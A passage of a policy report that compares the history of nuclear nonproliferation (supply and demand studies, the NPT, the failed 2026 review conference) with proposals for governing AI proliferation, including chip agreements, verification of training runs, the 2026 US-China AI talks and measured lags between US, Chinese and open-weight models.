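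Kroenig lists North Korea among the countries that received Pakistani help, beginning in 1997. That help probably did little for North Korea's first bomb, which used plutonium from a reactor that North Korean engineers had modelled on a published British design. North Korea had already been extracting plutonium before Pakistan's help began. Pakistani centrifuges mattered more for the later uranium programme.

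South Korea and Taiwan had better industries and more foreign contacts, and both stopped their weapons programmes. South Korea's president, Park Chung-hee, started one in the early 1970s after the United States withdrew a division of its troops, and arranged to buy a reprocessing plant from France. The United States threatened to withhold support for South Korea's power reactors and to reconsider the alliance, and South Korea cancelled the purchase in 1976. Taiwan dismantled its reprocessing work in the late 1970s under similar pressure. It apparently started again, then shut down its research reactor in 1988 after a senior nuclear official who had been informing the CIA defected.

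South Korea, Taiwan and North Korea all faced a serious military threat, and all wanted a bomb at some point. But South Korea and Taiwan relied on the United States for defence and trade, while North Korea had little of either to lose. *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, by Miller (2014), builds a general theory on this difference.

### What the statistical studies found

Quantitative researchers usually divide the causes of proliferation into supply (whether a state can build a bomb) and demand (whether it wants one). In *Determinants of Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, Jo and Gartzke (2007) model separately whether a state has a weapons programme and whether it has a weapon. Security fears help predict both. Technical capability also helps predict which states start programmes, while economic capacity and domestic politics help predict which states end up with weapons. NPT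 members were less likely to start a programme, but Jo and Gartzke found no sign that the treaty's existence had reduced proliferation worldwide.

Kroenig concentrates on supply. The data cover 156 countries from 1945 to 2000 and record whether each had ever received "sensitive" assistance: help with designing or building a weapon, a significant quantity of weapons-grade material, or help with an enrichment or reprocessing plant. The method is a Cox hazard model, which estimates the risk that a country acquires the bomb in a given year if it has not done so already:

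h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …)

Here h₀ is a baseline risk and each x is a characteristic of the country, such as wealth or an alliance. Raising an x by one unit multiplies the risk by e to the power of its coefficient, β. For sensitive assistance β is 2.093, so assistance multiplies the risk by 8.1, an increase of 711 per cent. The increase is 338 per cent among the 18 countries that had weapons programmes, and more than 1,200 per cent when Kroenig compares recipients only with otherwise similar non-recipients.

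Basic industrial capacity, which Kroenig defines by domestic steelmaking and electricity generation, also multiplies the risk of proliferation by about 31. His coefficients for factors that affect demand for weapons imply that a long-running rivalry multiplies the risk by about 11 and that a defence pact with a nuclear power cuts it by more than 80 per cent, though both estimates are statistically weak. Kroenig concludes that the ability to build weapons explains the pattern better than the desire for them.

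The percentages are less certain than they look, because only nine countries acquired nuclear weapons in the period and the main model has nine explanatory variables. Its standard error implies that assistance could multiply the risk by anywhere from about 2 to 28. For countries with programmes, the lower limit is barely above no effect. The average risk is also low, at about 0.15 per cent a year (nine acquisitions in 5,901 country-years), so a country with eight times that risk would still be very unlikely to acquire a bomb in any given year.

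Sensitive assistance is neither necessary nor sufficient for acquiring nuclear weapons. Six of the nine countries that acquired them did so without it. India is among the six because a research reactor does not count as sensitive assistance. Four of the twelve recipients in Kroenig's data have nuclear weapons today: China, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea. The text describes Egypt as a country that suppliers repeatedly turned away, yet the list of recipients includes it for French help with reprocessing in 1980.

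Assistance may also partly reflect demand, because a government that badly wants a bomb will search harder for a supplier. Kroenig's matching accounts for wealth, industry, rivalries and alliances, but not for how much a government wants a bomb. South Korea illustrates a related difficulty. It counts as a country that received no help and built no bomb, but American pressure caused both outcomes by leading Seoul to give up the purchase, which left France without a buyer.

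The evidence on civilian nuclear assistance is less clear. Gartzke and Kroenig (2014) report Brown and Kaplow's finding that the IAEA's technical cooperation raises the probability of proliferation. Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, finds that countries with nuclear power are no more likely to seek or acquire weapons than countries without it. Power programmes attract monitoring and give a country more to lose from sanctions. Both findings can be right, since technical help can give weapons-relevant skills to a country that has no power industry to protect.

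Miller's study of sanctions examines states' demand for nuclear weapons, using a global sample from 1950 to 2000, a new data set of American sanctions and case studies of South Korea and Taiwan. It finds that sanctions failed to halt programmes already under way, but that the threat of them deterred countries that depended on the United States from starting new ones after Congress passed laws in the late 1970s that made the threat credible. Counting only the cases where the United States imposed sanctions makes them look useless, because it leaves out the countries that were deterred and includes only governments that had little to lose.

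The timing of nuclear programmes also fits, since nearly a dozen countries started one between 1960 and 1980 and only a couple have done so since, according to a Brown University profile of the researcher Nicholas Miller. *Hegemony and nuclear proliferation*, Miller's 2014 thesis, adds an exception to the rule about programmes already under way. A credible threat can stop one if the country depends on the United States and had underestimated the risk of sanctions, as happened in Taiwan.

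But the Suppliers Group also dates from the mid-1970s, so tighter supply could explain part of the decline. The South Korean case suggests that the two causes are hard to separate even in principle, because the United States put pressure on buyers and sellers at the same time.

### Whether the treaty restrained its members

Almost every country has joined the NPT, and very few members have sought a bomb. But the treaty may explain little of this restraint, because governments choose whether to join. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* describes three kinds of member: a country that never wanted the bomb, one that did but joined reluctantly under pressure, and one whose later leaders regret that an earlier government signed. The treaty changes nothing for the first kind, but all three have reason to present themselves as uninterested in the bomb.

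A simple comparison can be misleading. Suppose, for example, that 90 countries have no interest in a bomb and 10 do, and that in any year a fifth of the interested countries pursue one, whether or not they have signed.

| | Members | Non-members |
|---|---|---|
| Countries with no interest | 80 | 10 |
| Countries that want a bomb | 5 | 5 |
| Share pursuing one in a given year | 1.2 per cent | 6.7 per cent |

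Non-members pursue weapons almost six times as often, although the treaty in this example has no effect at all.

Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to correct for this problem in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016). They estimated how likely each country was to ratify the treaty in each year and compared members with non-members that closely resembled them. Members had a 1.14 per cent annual probability of pursuing a weapon, about 83 per cent lower than the 6.65 per cent for non-members. Members were also less likely to acquire weapons.

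These figures happen to be almost the same as those in the invented example. The result depends on whether the matching captured how much each government wanted a bomb. Fuhrmann and Lupu acknowledge that their measure of that desire is imperfect, and they calculate that any missing factor would have to be quite large to reverse their result. According to the CSIS analysis, theirs is the most credible statistical answer so far, but the treaty's effect may be impossible to identify because nobody can assign membership at random or observe a world without the treaty. Of the thirteen quantitative studies that Fuhrmann and Lupu summarise, six found less proliferation among members and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship.

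On balance, the evidence suggests that the treaty did limit the spread of nuclear weapons somewhat. Iraq and North Korea both signed it and were caught cheating, so its members were not all countries with no interest in the weapons. Membership gave inspectors a right of access and gave other governments a clear violation to punish. The size of the effect is much less certain than a reader might conclude from the 83 per cent figure.

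### Whether technology is still a barrier

R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear security researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014) that supply controls have lost most of their power. Modern centrifuges are difficult to make, but a state that wants a few bombs can use a basic design from around 1960. Kemp argues that nearly any state could now build this design without foreign help or materials that exporters can control. He draws on the history of centrifuge development in twenty countries and on once-secret American studies that had reached similar conclusions. A small centrifuge plant is also hard to detect. If Kemp is right, limiting the spread of nuclear weapons depends mainly on the political decisions of governments that could build a bomb.

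Gernot Zippe, an Austrian engineer who had developed centrifuges as a prisoner in the Soviet Union, reproduced the work at the University of Virginia in the late 1950s. The resulting reports on the basic design were already public when the American government decided in 1960 to classify further research and asked its allies to do the same.

Iraq is the hardest case to reconcile with Kemp's argument. Kroenig describes how it tried centrifuges, chemical enrichment, ion exchange and lasers between 1981 and 1991, spent billions of dollars, and failed with each before settling on an older electromagnetic method. Centrifuge rotors move at about 300 metres a second, and inexperienced engineers often cannot stop them from crashing. Libya failed even though it had the parts. Both countries had money and determined leaders, so "within reach" must mean within reach of a well-run programme, which many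 governments cannot organise. Poor management may explain these failures just as well as export controls do, and if so, the barrier would remain without the controls.

The two positions are compatible because supplier controls can delay a weapons programme without stopping it permanently. They forced Iraq and Pakistan onto slower and more expensive routes, though Kemp is probably right that they cannot stop a capable state for good. The delay left time for the Gulf War of 1991 to end Iraq's programme before it produced a bomb, and for Libya's leaders to change their minds about seeking one, but Pakistan completed its programme despite the delay.

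Military force has a similar record. Israel's 1981 strike destroyed the reactor at the centre of Iraq's programme, and Iraq began its long search for a way to enrich uranium that same year. The strike closed the plutonium route but may have pushed Iraq towards methods that were easier to hide.

### The regime in 2026

If much of the restraint is political, it can weaken without any change in technology. According to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026), delegates from 130 states met in New York for four weeks for the treaty's periodic review and failed to agree. On 22 May the conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, declined to put the draft to a decision. One important obstacle was a sentence saying that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. Diplomats said the United States insisted on it. Iran refused, and objected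 that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its safeguarded nuclear sites.

The 2026 NPT Review Conference was the third in a row to fail, after those of 2015 and 2022. The last agreed final document dates from 2010, according to Jiji Press' *NPT Review Conference Ends without Final Document* (2026). Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, blames a habit of letting one regional dispute block everything else. Viet, however, said that more than one section had caused difficulties. Negotiators had already weakened the text to save it. Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026) reports that they removed concerns about North Korea's programme and a direct call for talks to replace New START, the treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, which had expired in February.

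The treaty remains in force, with 191 members, and its next review cycle ends in 2031, according to Việt Nam News' *11th NPT Review Conference under Việt Nam’s presidency concludes* (2026). The lack of a final document does not release any state from a promise not to build nuclear weapons, but Viet called the third failure to agree on one disastrous for the regime.

Weaker alliances are probably the more serious danger, because so much of the restraint has depended on them. The European Leadership Network (2026) reports that doubts about American protection have made a European deterrent, or wider sharing of NATO's nuclear weapons, seem logical to many members of the alliance. Miller (2024) also sees allies losing confidence in the United States, and notes that America's shrinking share of the civilian nuclear market leaves it with less to withhold. Countries also have less reason to trust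 an American offer. Miller (2019) argues that sanctions relief must be prompt and meaningful for bargains to work. After the attacks on Iran, a government might conclude that opening its sites to inspectors offers little protection.

### How much domestic law contributed

In March 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have military nuclear capabilities by the 1970s. The secret study behind the warning named eight countries that might acquire weapons by 1973: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel. Only China and Israel did. India and South Africa built weapons later, and South Africa then dismantled its six warheads. The other four never built any. In eighty years, ten countries have built their own bomb.

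Kennedy's forecast was much more accurate about how many countries would be able to build nuclear weapons than about how many would choose to. Around two dozen countries now have some of the means, which is at the top of the forecast's range. The study even expected the cost of a weapon to fall by a factor of two to five. Officials wrongly assumed that countries able to build the bomb would build it. In 1960 the British politician Denis Healey wrote that every country able to do so had so far done it.

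Secrecy, export controls and military strikes targeted states' ability to build the bomb, and they only delayed determined governments at most. They did more against poorly organised programmes such as Libya's. Security guarantees and the threat of sanctions mainly changed whether states wanted the bomb, and they account for the clearest reversals, in South Korea and Taiwan. The Non-Proliferation Treaty affected both ability and motive, since inspections slowed cheating and a shared promise not to acquire the bomb reassured neighbours. All 33 countries in Latin America and the Caribbean eventually signed a regional treaty making the same promise to one another. Robichaud thinks that a global norm against acquiring the bomb may matter more than any of these measures. That is possible, but the effect of a norm is even harder to separate from other causes than the effect of the treaty.

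Domestic rules did little on their own to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. The Atomic Energy Act did not prevent a Soviet or a British bomb, and a Dutch prosecution did not stop Khan. Export laws worked better once the main suppliers passed similar ones, though goods still got out through countries that had none. The American sanctions laws of the late 1970s were also domestic, but they had much more effect abroad than the secrecy law because they threatened the aid, trade and protection that other governments needed from the United States. Their effect still depended on Washington's willingness to carry out the threat. The United States cut off aid to Pakistan in 1979 over its enrichment programme, then restored it in 1981 because it needed Pakistan's help against the Soviet army in Afghanistan.

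## Expert argument over the nuclear comparison

Much of the debate about AI proliferation is about what this nuclear history implies. People who argue from it by analogy claim first that a feature of nuclear technology, such as the scarcity of enriched uranium, made the controls work, and second that AI has or lacks that feature. The first claim is uncertain because nobody knows how much of the restraint came from controls and how much from governments that never wanted a bomb. Comparing chips with uranium more carefully helps settle only the second claim. The uncertainty about the first claim is a problem for sceptics as well as advocates, because the lack of an AI equivalent of uranium matters only to the extent that uranium's scarcity made the nuclear controls work.

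*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that use nuclear history to make recommendations about AI. The works cover the early years of a new technology, strategy between rival powers, international institutions and domestic safety rules. Hatz finds that the comparison can be useful even where the technologies differ. It provides concepts, such as nuclear deterrence, which Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang adapted to AI projects, and examples of failed approaches to avoid. It also makes drastic proposals easier to discuss, because governments seriously considered some in the 1940s.

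But researchers can draw different lessons from the same episode. The Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal to the United Nations, would have given an international body a monopoly on dangerous nuclear activities, but the Soviet Union rejected it. Of the works in Hatz's review, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) treat such plans as evidence that a crisis can make radical options politically possible, while Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) conclude that rivals will reject any plan that locks in one country's lead. Researchers can't determine from history which lesson applies to AI, because there has been only one nuclear age. Hatz's favourable view of the analogy may also partly reflect which works the review included. The search excluded works that discussed the comparison without examining a nuclear case closely, which probably removed some critics of the analogy.

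### Three differences from nuclear technology

In *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, Horowitz and Kahn (2025) describe the nuclear regime as an export cartel, a group of sellers who agree on who may buy. A cartel can deny buyers only what they can't get elsewhere. Horowitz and Kahn argue that AI differs from nuclear technology in three ways that make such a cartel unworkable or unsuitable.

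The first difference is that AI is a general-purpose technology. Nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy, and the most important geopolitical use of nuclear technology is the bomb. AI has uses throughout the economy, and even its military uses are mostly in areas such as logistics and decision support. Klyman and Piliero (2024) argue in *AI and the A-bomb* that peaceful and harmful AI systems can't be separated the way civilian and military nuclear work can, since a model that helps chemists find drugs could also help a terrorist make a neurotoxin. The nuclear division is less sharp than they suggest, because a plant that enriches uranium for reactors can enrich it further for bombs. Still, a country can run reactors on imported fuel without owning such a plant, whereas a developer may have to withhold a whole model to withhold one dangerous skill. Denying access to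 AI therefore sacrifices more beneficial uses, but this doesn't show that denial would fail.

Horowitz and Kahn's second premise is that AI has no input as easy to control as plutonium or enriched uranium. They accept that chips come closest. TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the advanced ones, using machines from a single Dutch company, ASML, and Nvidia dominates their design. But smugglers have reportedly moved large numbers of chips to China, Chinese companies have strong reasons to develop their own, and better algorithms reduce the number needed. Chip controls can therefore be evaded, and they weaken with time. The same was true of nuclear controls, as the Khan network and Kemp's argument about simple centrifuges show, so here AI and nuclear technology differ in degree. The larger difference is that a state that obtains a model's weights can copy them as often as it likes, whereas each additional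 bomb requires more nuclear material.

The third premise is that AI's strategic value rises by degrees. Even one crude bomb transforms a state's position, whereas an old AI model is only a somewhat worse tool than a new one. Horowitz and Kahn allow that superintelligence might be an exception if it gave the first country to build it a lasting advantage. Their premise partly supports controls, because even if denial eventually fails, a state that is kept a year behind has weaker tools for that year. But gradual progress also leaves a treaty with no obvious threshold, because no event marks the arrival of a dangerous model the way a nuclear test shows that a state has a bomb.

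They also argue that states would have far less reason to stockpile chips if open models just behind the frontier were good enough for most business, criminal and military purposes. States would still have reason to stockpile them for tasks that need thousands of copies of a model at once.

Horowitz and Kahn recommend building on bodies such as the International Civil Aviation Organization, which sets common standards for technology that many countries already have. Such standards might make AI safer to use but would not keep it from anyone. They do accept that export controls can give a country time before its competitors catch up.

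### Verification, self-interest and lost benefits

In *Regulating AI Development*, Steven Koonin (2026), a former under secretary for science at the US Department of Energy, distinguishes two meanings of "regulating AI." He considers it feasible to govern how companies and agencies use AI at home, but restraining the development of more capable models worldwide faces three constraints.

The first constraint is verification. Koonin ranks technologies by how easily they can be detected, with nuclear weapons the easiest and AI the hardest. Biological weapons fall in between, because makers of synthetic DNA can screen orders for dangerous sequences and large trials need human or animal subjects. In Koonin's view, AI offers inspectors nothing comparable, because chips are on general sale, methods are openly published, and a training run looks from the outside like computer weather forecasting.

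The second obstacle is national self-interest. Koonin argues that states keep agreements as long as compliance requires little sacrifice, and that AI promises military as well as economic power. Outsiders could verify compliance in democracies but not in closed states, which could therefore in practice choose whether to comply. A treaty might then restrain only the countries that cause least concern. But other governments can change a state's incentives to comply, as the United States did with South Korea's nuclear programme. An AI agreement would need threats or rewards large enough to outweigh the value of the technology.

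The third constraint is AI's civilian value. A country could give up nuclear weapons and still have a modern economy, but giving up advanced AI would mean forgoing better diagnoses, new drugs, higher crop yields and many other benefits. Koonin expects doctors, farmers and software developers to oppose lasting restraint. If nuclear restraint depended mostly on what governments wanted, this difference weakens the analogy more than the lack of an AI equivalent of uranium does.

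However, how much a country gives up depends on the measure. Halting development or cutting off chips would sacrifice many of the benefits that Koonin lists. Securing model weights or screening customers before giving them access to a few dangerous capabilities would sacrifice far fewer, so lost benefits are a much weaker argument against most measures for developers.

Koonin also explains why domestic supervision of AI developers might fail where bank supervision succeeds. A bank can't easily escape its supervisor because it needs a charter, deposit insurance and access to the central bank, but an AI developer could move abroad or publish its model. Koonin still recommends that developers in the United States keep records of capabilities, tests and incidents for a government body to inspect, as long as nobody mistakes this for control over development elsewhere.

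### The case for a chip agreement

Supervisors could use access to advanced chips to control AI developers, much as they use charters to control banks. Haydn Belfield of the University of Cambridge develops this idea into a "Secure Chips Agreement" in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024). Each member country would first require its frontier developers to notify the government before their largest training runs, protect their model weights, report large data centres and submit models for testing. An international agency would then check whether the country was enforcing these rules. Members would export large quantities of the best chips only to countries that passed.

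Belfield argues that the chip supply chain is easier to control than the nuclear supply chain. Each item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list of dual-use goods has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making advanced chips depend on one to three companies. The essential firms are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, so a handful of friendly governments could start the agreement. A register of who owns the chips could begin with reports from six companies. Stockpiling would give a buyer only limited protection, because new chips soon make old ones uncompetitive.

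The agreement would be a supplier control that requires countries to adopt the developer measures in exchange for access to chips. An American rule about securing model weights does not bind a company in Abu Dhabi, but the United Arab Emirates might adopt an equivalent rule to keep importing chips. American sanctions laws gained influence abroad in a similar way. The proposal therefore answers part of Koonin's objection about jurisdiction, at least for countries that depend on imported chips and want to train large models.

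Having few suppliers makes an agreement easier to reach, but it doesn't stop a determined buyer from finding a substitute. Belfield judged in 2024 that smuggling was small and that an independent Chinese supply chain was years or decades away. The first judgement conflicts with the reports of large-scale smuggling that Horowitz and Kahn cite. Belfield also expects complaints, like those made about the Non-Proliferation Treaty, that countries are divided into those allowed to have the technology and those that are not. China would probably stay outside the inspection agency, though the chip agreement would offer it a way to regain access.

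Published weights are a bigger gap. In Hatz's summary, Sastry and colleagues, including Belfield, acknowledge in a 2024 study of compute governance that the release of trained weights has no direct nuclear parallel and could undermine controls on hardware. The agreement would limit how many copies of a downloaded model a country could run, but it would not stop the country from having the model.

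### What inspectors could see

Koonin writes that a national AI programme has no "unique observable footprint", giving the example of a model with 70 billion parameters, or individual weights, trained on rented computers. Belfield considers much larger training runs and forecasts that one at the frontier in 2030 could use 2 × 10²⁹ calculations, tens of millions of chips and 5 gigawatts of electricity, about as much as a city of a million people consumes.

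A rough calculation shows how different these cases are. A common rule of thumb puts training at six calculations per parameter for each token, or fragment of text, in the training data. With 2 trillion tokens, Koonin's model would need

6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (2 × 10¹²) ≈ 8 × 10²³ calculations

A thousand Nvidia H100 chips working at a typical speed could finish the smaller run in under a month, drawing one or two megawatts. Belfield's run is about 240,000 times larger. A 5-gigawatt site would be hard to hide from satellites or keep out of electricity records, but a thousand chips in an ordinary data centre could easily go unnoticed. Running a single copy of a finished model is even harder to detect.

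Koonin is right that seeing a large data centre does not reveal what its chips are computing. Nuclear inspectors have a similar problem at an enrichment plant, which is why they go inside to measure the material. Belfield suggests that auditors could receive anonymised usage reports and send coded challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that failed to answer in time might be busy with an undeclared training run. Baker (2023), which Hatz also reviews, argues that such methods could make the problem no harder than those nuclear inspectors have handled, if governments develop the methods early and focus on hardware. The methods need either the host country's consent or control over the chips' design. Belfield acknowledges that they also work less well if developers learn to spread one training run over many small sites.

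Better algorithms also limit how long detection works for any fixed capability, because they reduce the compute it requires. If that requirement fell tenfold a year, a capability that first needed Belfield's 5-gigawatt run would need only the thousand-chip run after about five and a half years. If it fell threefold a year, this would take just over eleven years.

Small training runs particularly complicate the narrow agreements that Koonin supports, such as a ban on using AI to design biological or chemical weapons, because a model specialised for that purpose could be small enough to leave almost no trace. Koonin's template is DNA order screening, which works because customers must ask a supplier for a physical product. Governments may find it easier to enforce the ban at DNA suppliers than at AI developers, although Koonin warns that AI could help people design dangerous sequences that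 existing databases would not recognise.

### The two fields part by part

| Feature | Nuclear weapons | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Controllable input | Enriched uranium or plutonium, without which there is no bomb | Advanced chips for training and mass use; a few GPUs for one copy |
| Cost of copying | Every bomb needs more material | Almost nothing once someone has the weights |
| Detectability | Reactors and tests are conspicuous; small centrifuge plants are not | Giant data centres are conspicuous, but their purpose isn't; small runs are easy to hide |
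| Civilian value | Electricity, medicine and research, mostly available without making bomb material | Uses in most of the economy, often from the same model that poses the danger |
| Number of suppliers | 6 to 59 makers of each listed dual-use item | One to three firms at many steps of chipmaking, but many developers of models |
| Agreement among great powers | Washington and Moscow both wanted to limit the number of nuclear states | Talks about risks and accidents, with no agreed limit on spread |
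| What members receive for restraint | Peaceful nuclear technology and, for some, an ally's protection | Chips, under Belfield's proposal |

The number of suppliers suggests that chips are easier to control than models. Chip controls need cooperation from a few governments and companies, while developer measures need it from every developer able to publish an equivalent model. Klyman and Piliero report that companies built 51 notable machine-learning models in 2023 and governments built two. Many of those models were far from dangerous, but the figures show how little of the technology governments hold directly. In the early nuclear age, by contrast, governments owned the programmes and most of the secrets.

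### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

Boudreaux and colleagues argue, in Hatz's account, that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once the United States and the Soviet Union were both vulnerable and saw an advantage in keeping other countries from getting the bomb. The two powers could support that aim while still competing with each other. The United States and China hold most of the world's AI computing power, so an agreement between them could have a similar effect. Their presidents discussed AI twice in the autumn of 2026.

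When Xi Jinping visited the United States from 23 to 25 September, the two presidents agreed that Iran should honour its commitment not to develop nuclear weapons, but they reached no similar agreement on denying AI to a third country. *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists the Iran agreement as its third item. The seventh item establishes an AI dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. It places no limit on development, open releases or sales to other countries.

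The US-China AI dialogue is part of the two countries' trade consultations. Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue* reports that Vice Premier He Lifeng and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent lead it, had already held a first session, and were due to hold the next by the end of November. Xi called for AI to remain under human control. Trump wrote before the summit that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, according to AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Afterwards he said the United States would not be "putting on brakes". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* also quotes him as saying the United States leads by a year or more and refusing to open the technology to China.

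The incident channel would depend on reporting by AI developers. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, explains in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The governments would then have to agree on which incidents were serious enough to pass on. Triolo suggests that an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country would probably qualify. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may be close to the most the relationship allows, because China is near enough to the lead to believe it can catch up.

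Xi and Trump met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports a plan to draw up further steps towards "strategic stability". Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi again asked for cooperation against AI safety risks. Three days earlier, the US Commerce Department had restricted remote access to advanced chips, and two Chinese ministries had objected. Washington's main supplier control therefore targets China, whose cooperation a wider agreement would need.

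Bessent announced the most specific result the next day. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he describes an understanding that neither side should launch a major military operation without human involvement. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included it. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that the governments have not explained what counts as a major operation or how anyone would check compliance.

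An unwritten understanding may still have some value. Klyman and Piliero argue that governments can restrain behaviour even when they can't contain a technology, and cite the 2015 pledge by Presidents Obama and Xi not to steal intellectual property by hacking. The Shenzhen understanding is of that type because it concerns how two governments use AI they already have. An agreement to limit proliferation would have to cover what their companies publish and sell to everyone else. China might have to stop its own developers from releasing certain open-weight models, and the United States might have to accept a common rule on releases even though Trump has declared his opposition to "any form of globalist regulation".

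## Measured gaps between US, Chinese and openly released models

Most measurements put the United States three to ten months ahead of China, less than the year or more that President Trump claimed in September. To measure a lag, researchers rate models on a common scale, take the trailing group's best score so far, and find when the leading group first reached it. If the best Chinese model in December matched the best American model of the previous May, the lag would be seven months.

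The scale has to combine many benchmarks, or standard tests, because, according to Epoch AI, a single one usually becomes too easy within one to three years. Once all the leading models score near 100 per cent on a test, its scores no longer show which is better. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) therefore call it a mistake to measure models from different years on one fixed set of benchmarks.

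### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Its method comes from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who sat different papers. Each model has a capability, C, and each benchmark has a difficulty, D, and a slope, α. The model's expected score on the benchmark is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

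A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent, and the benchmark's slope determines how sharply scores rise around that point. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the example of two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4. A model that improved from 140 to 150 on the index should go from 25 to 72 per cent on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles with a slope of 0.21, but only from 39 to 59 per cent on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks with a slope of 0.08.

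Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, using only benchmark scores. A model needs at least four scores between 10 and 90 per cent to be included. Two models tested on different benchmarks can still be compared if other models were tested on both benchmarks. The units are arbitrary, so Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The uncertainty can be large. In data from May 2026, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6, with a range from 148.4 to 159.3. That range includes the scores of both GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

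*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* likens ECI points to IQ points, because modelling assumptions determine how much ability each point represents. This has little effect on a lag measured in months, which depends mainly on which models score higher and when they came out. Averaging is a more serious problem. Interconnects, a newsletter whose author works on the open Olmo models, warns that a model can do dramatically worse on one test without this showing in the average. That test may be the only one that matters to an actor who only wants to break into computers.

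### The estimates

Epoch AI has used the index to compare Chinese models with American ones, and open-weight models with closed ones, which customers can use only through the developer's servers. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* also lists a separate comparison of hacking ability. Others have used different tests:

- The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models on hacking tasks in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*
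- *How far behind are open models?*, by the team that runs WeirdML, compares results on 17 benchmarks.
- Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, used METR's data on how long a task models can complete, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.
- Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counts the days that individual open models took to reach earlier frontier scores.

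| Follower | Period or date | Lag behind the leaders | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese models | 2023 to December 2025 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 | Epoch AI |
| Open-weight models | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months on average | Epoch AI |
| Open-weight models | January to May 2026 | 4 months on average | Epoch AI |
| Open-weight models, public tests | 2026 | 4–6 months | *How far behind are open models?* |
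| Open-weight models, private tests | 2026 | 8–10 months | *How far behind are open models?* |
| Open-weight models, hacking | July 2026 | 4–7 months | AISI |
| Open-weight models, length of task | September 2026 | 4.4 months | Mozilla, in Tom's Hardware |
| Open-weight models, hacking | October 2026 | 6–7 months | Epoch AI |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot AI, China) | December 2026 | 93 days | Raschka |
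| Ergo (Amazon, United States) | December 2026 | 177 days | Raschka |

Chinese models trail by seven months and open-weight models by only three or four, which is odd because nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight. Part of the difference comes from early American open models such as Meta's Llama. When the WeirdML team counted only Chinese open models, the gap was about the same as for all open models from July 2024 onward, but notably larger before then. The maximum Chinese lag of 14 months also comes from that earlier period, because no Chinese model passed GPT-4, released in March 2023, until May 2024.

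The rest probably comes from the rule for deciding when a trailing model has caught up. In the Chinese comparison, Epoch AI treated two models as equal if their scores were within one point. In the 2026 comparison of open and closed models, it repeatedly resampled the benchmark data and counted an open model as level if it came out ahead in at least 5 per cent of the samples, so an open model could count as level despite a lower score. When Epoch AI required the open model to have the higher score, the lag grew from four months to six.

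Under the stricter rule, Kimi K2.6 was already five months behind when Moonshot AI released it on 20 April 2026. It scored 151.6, which Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed on 18 November 2025. By the end of May it was more than six months behind, because the lag grows every day until the follower releases a better model.

The apparent rise from three months to four is weak evidence that the gap is widening, since it compares an average over almost three years with an average over five months. Mozilla's data suggest that the gap is narrowing, with the length of task open models can complete doubling every 3.9 months, against 5.5 months for closed models. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months. But the WeirdML team found that the gap was smallest in January 2025, when DeepSeek released its R1 model, and has grown since. Mozilla also campaigns for open models, and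 its chief technology officer has described its report as partly advocacy.

Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag of 93 days is among the shortest recent ones, but the figure depends on the index used. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) attributes the figure to the Progress Index, which launched only in late October. On the testing company Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, the model scores 46 or 47, which is 11 to 12 points behind the leading closed models. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* gave it 55 while it was still listed as proprietary, so scores from different dates may not be comparable. Moonshot AI introduced the model on 23 October and published its weights on 4 November, so anyone who needed the weights had to wait another 12 days.

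### Public tests, private tests and unreleased models

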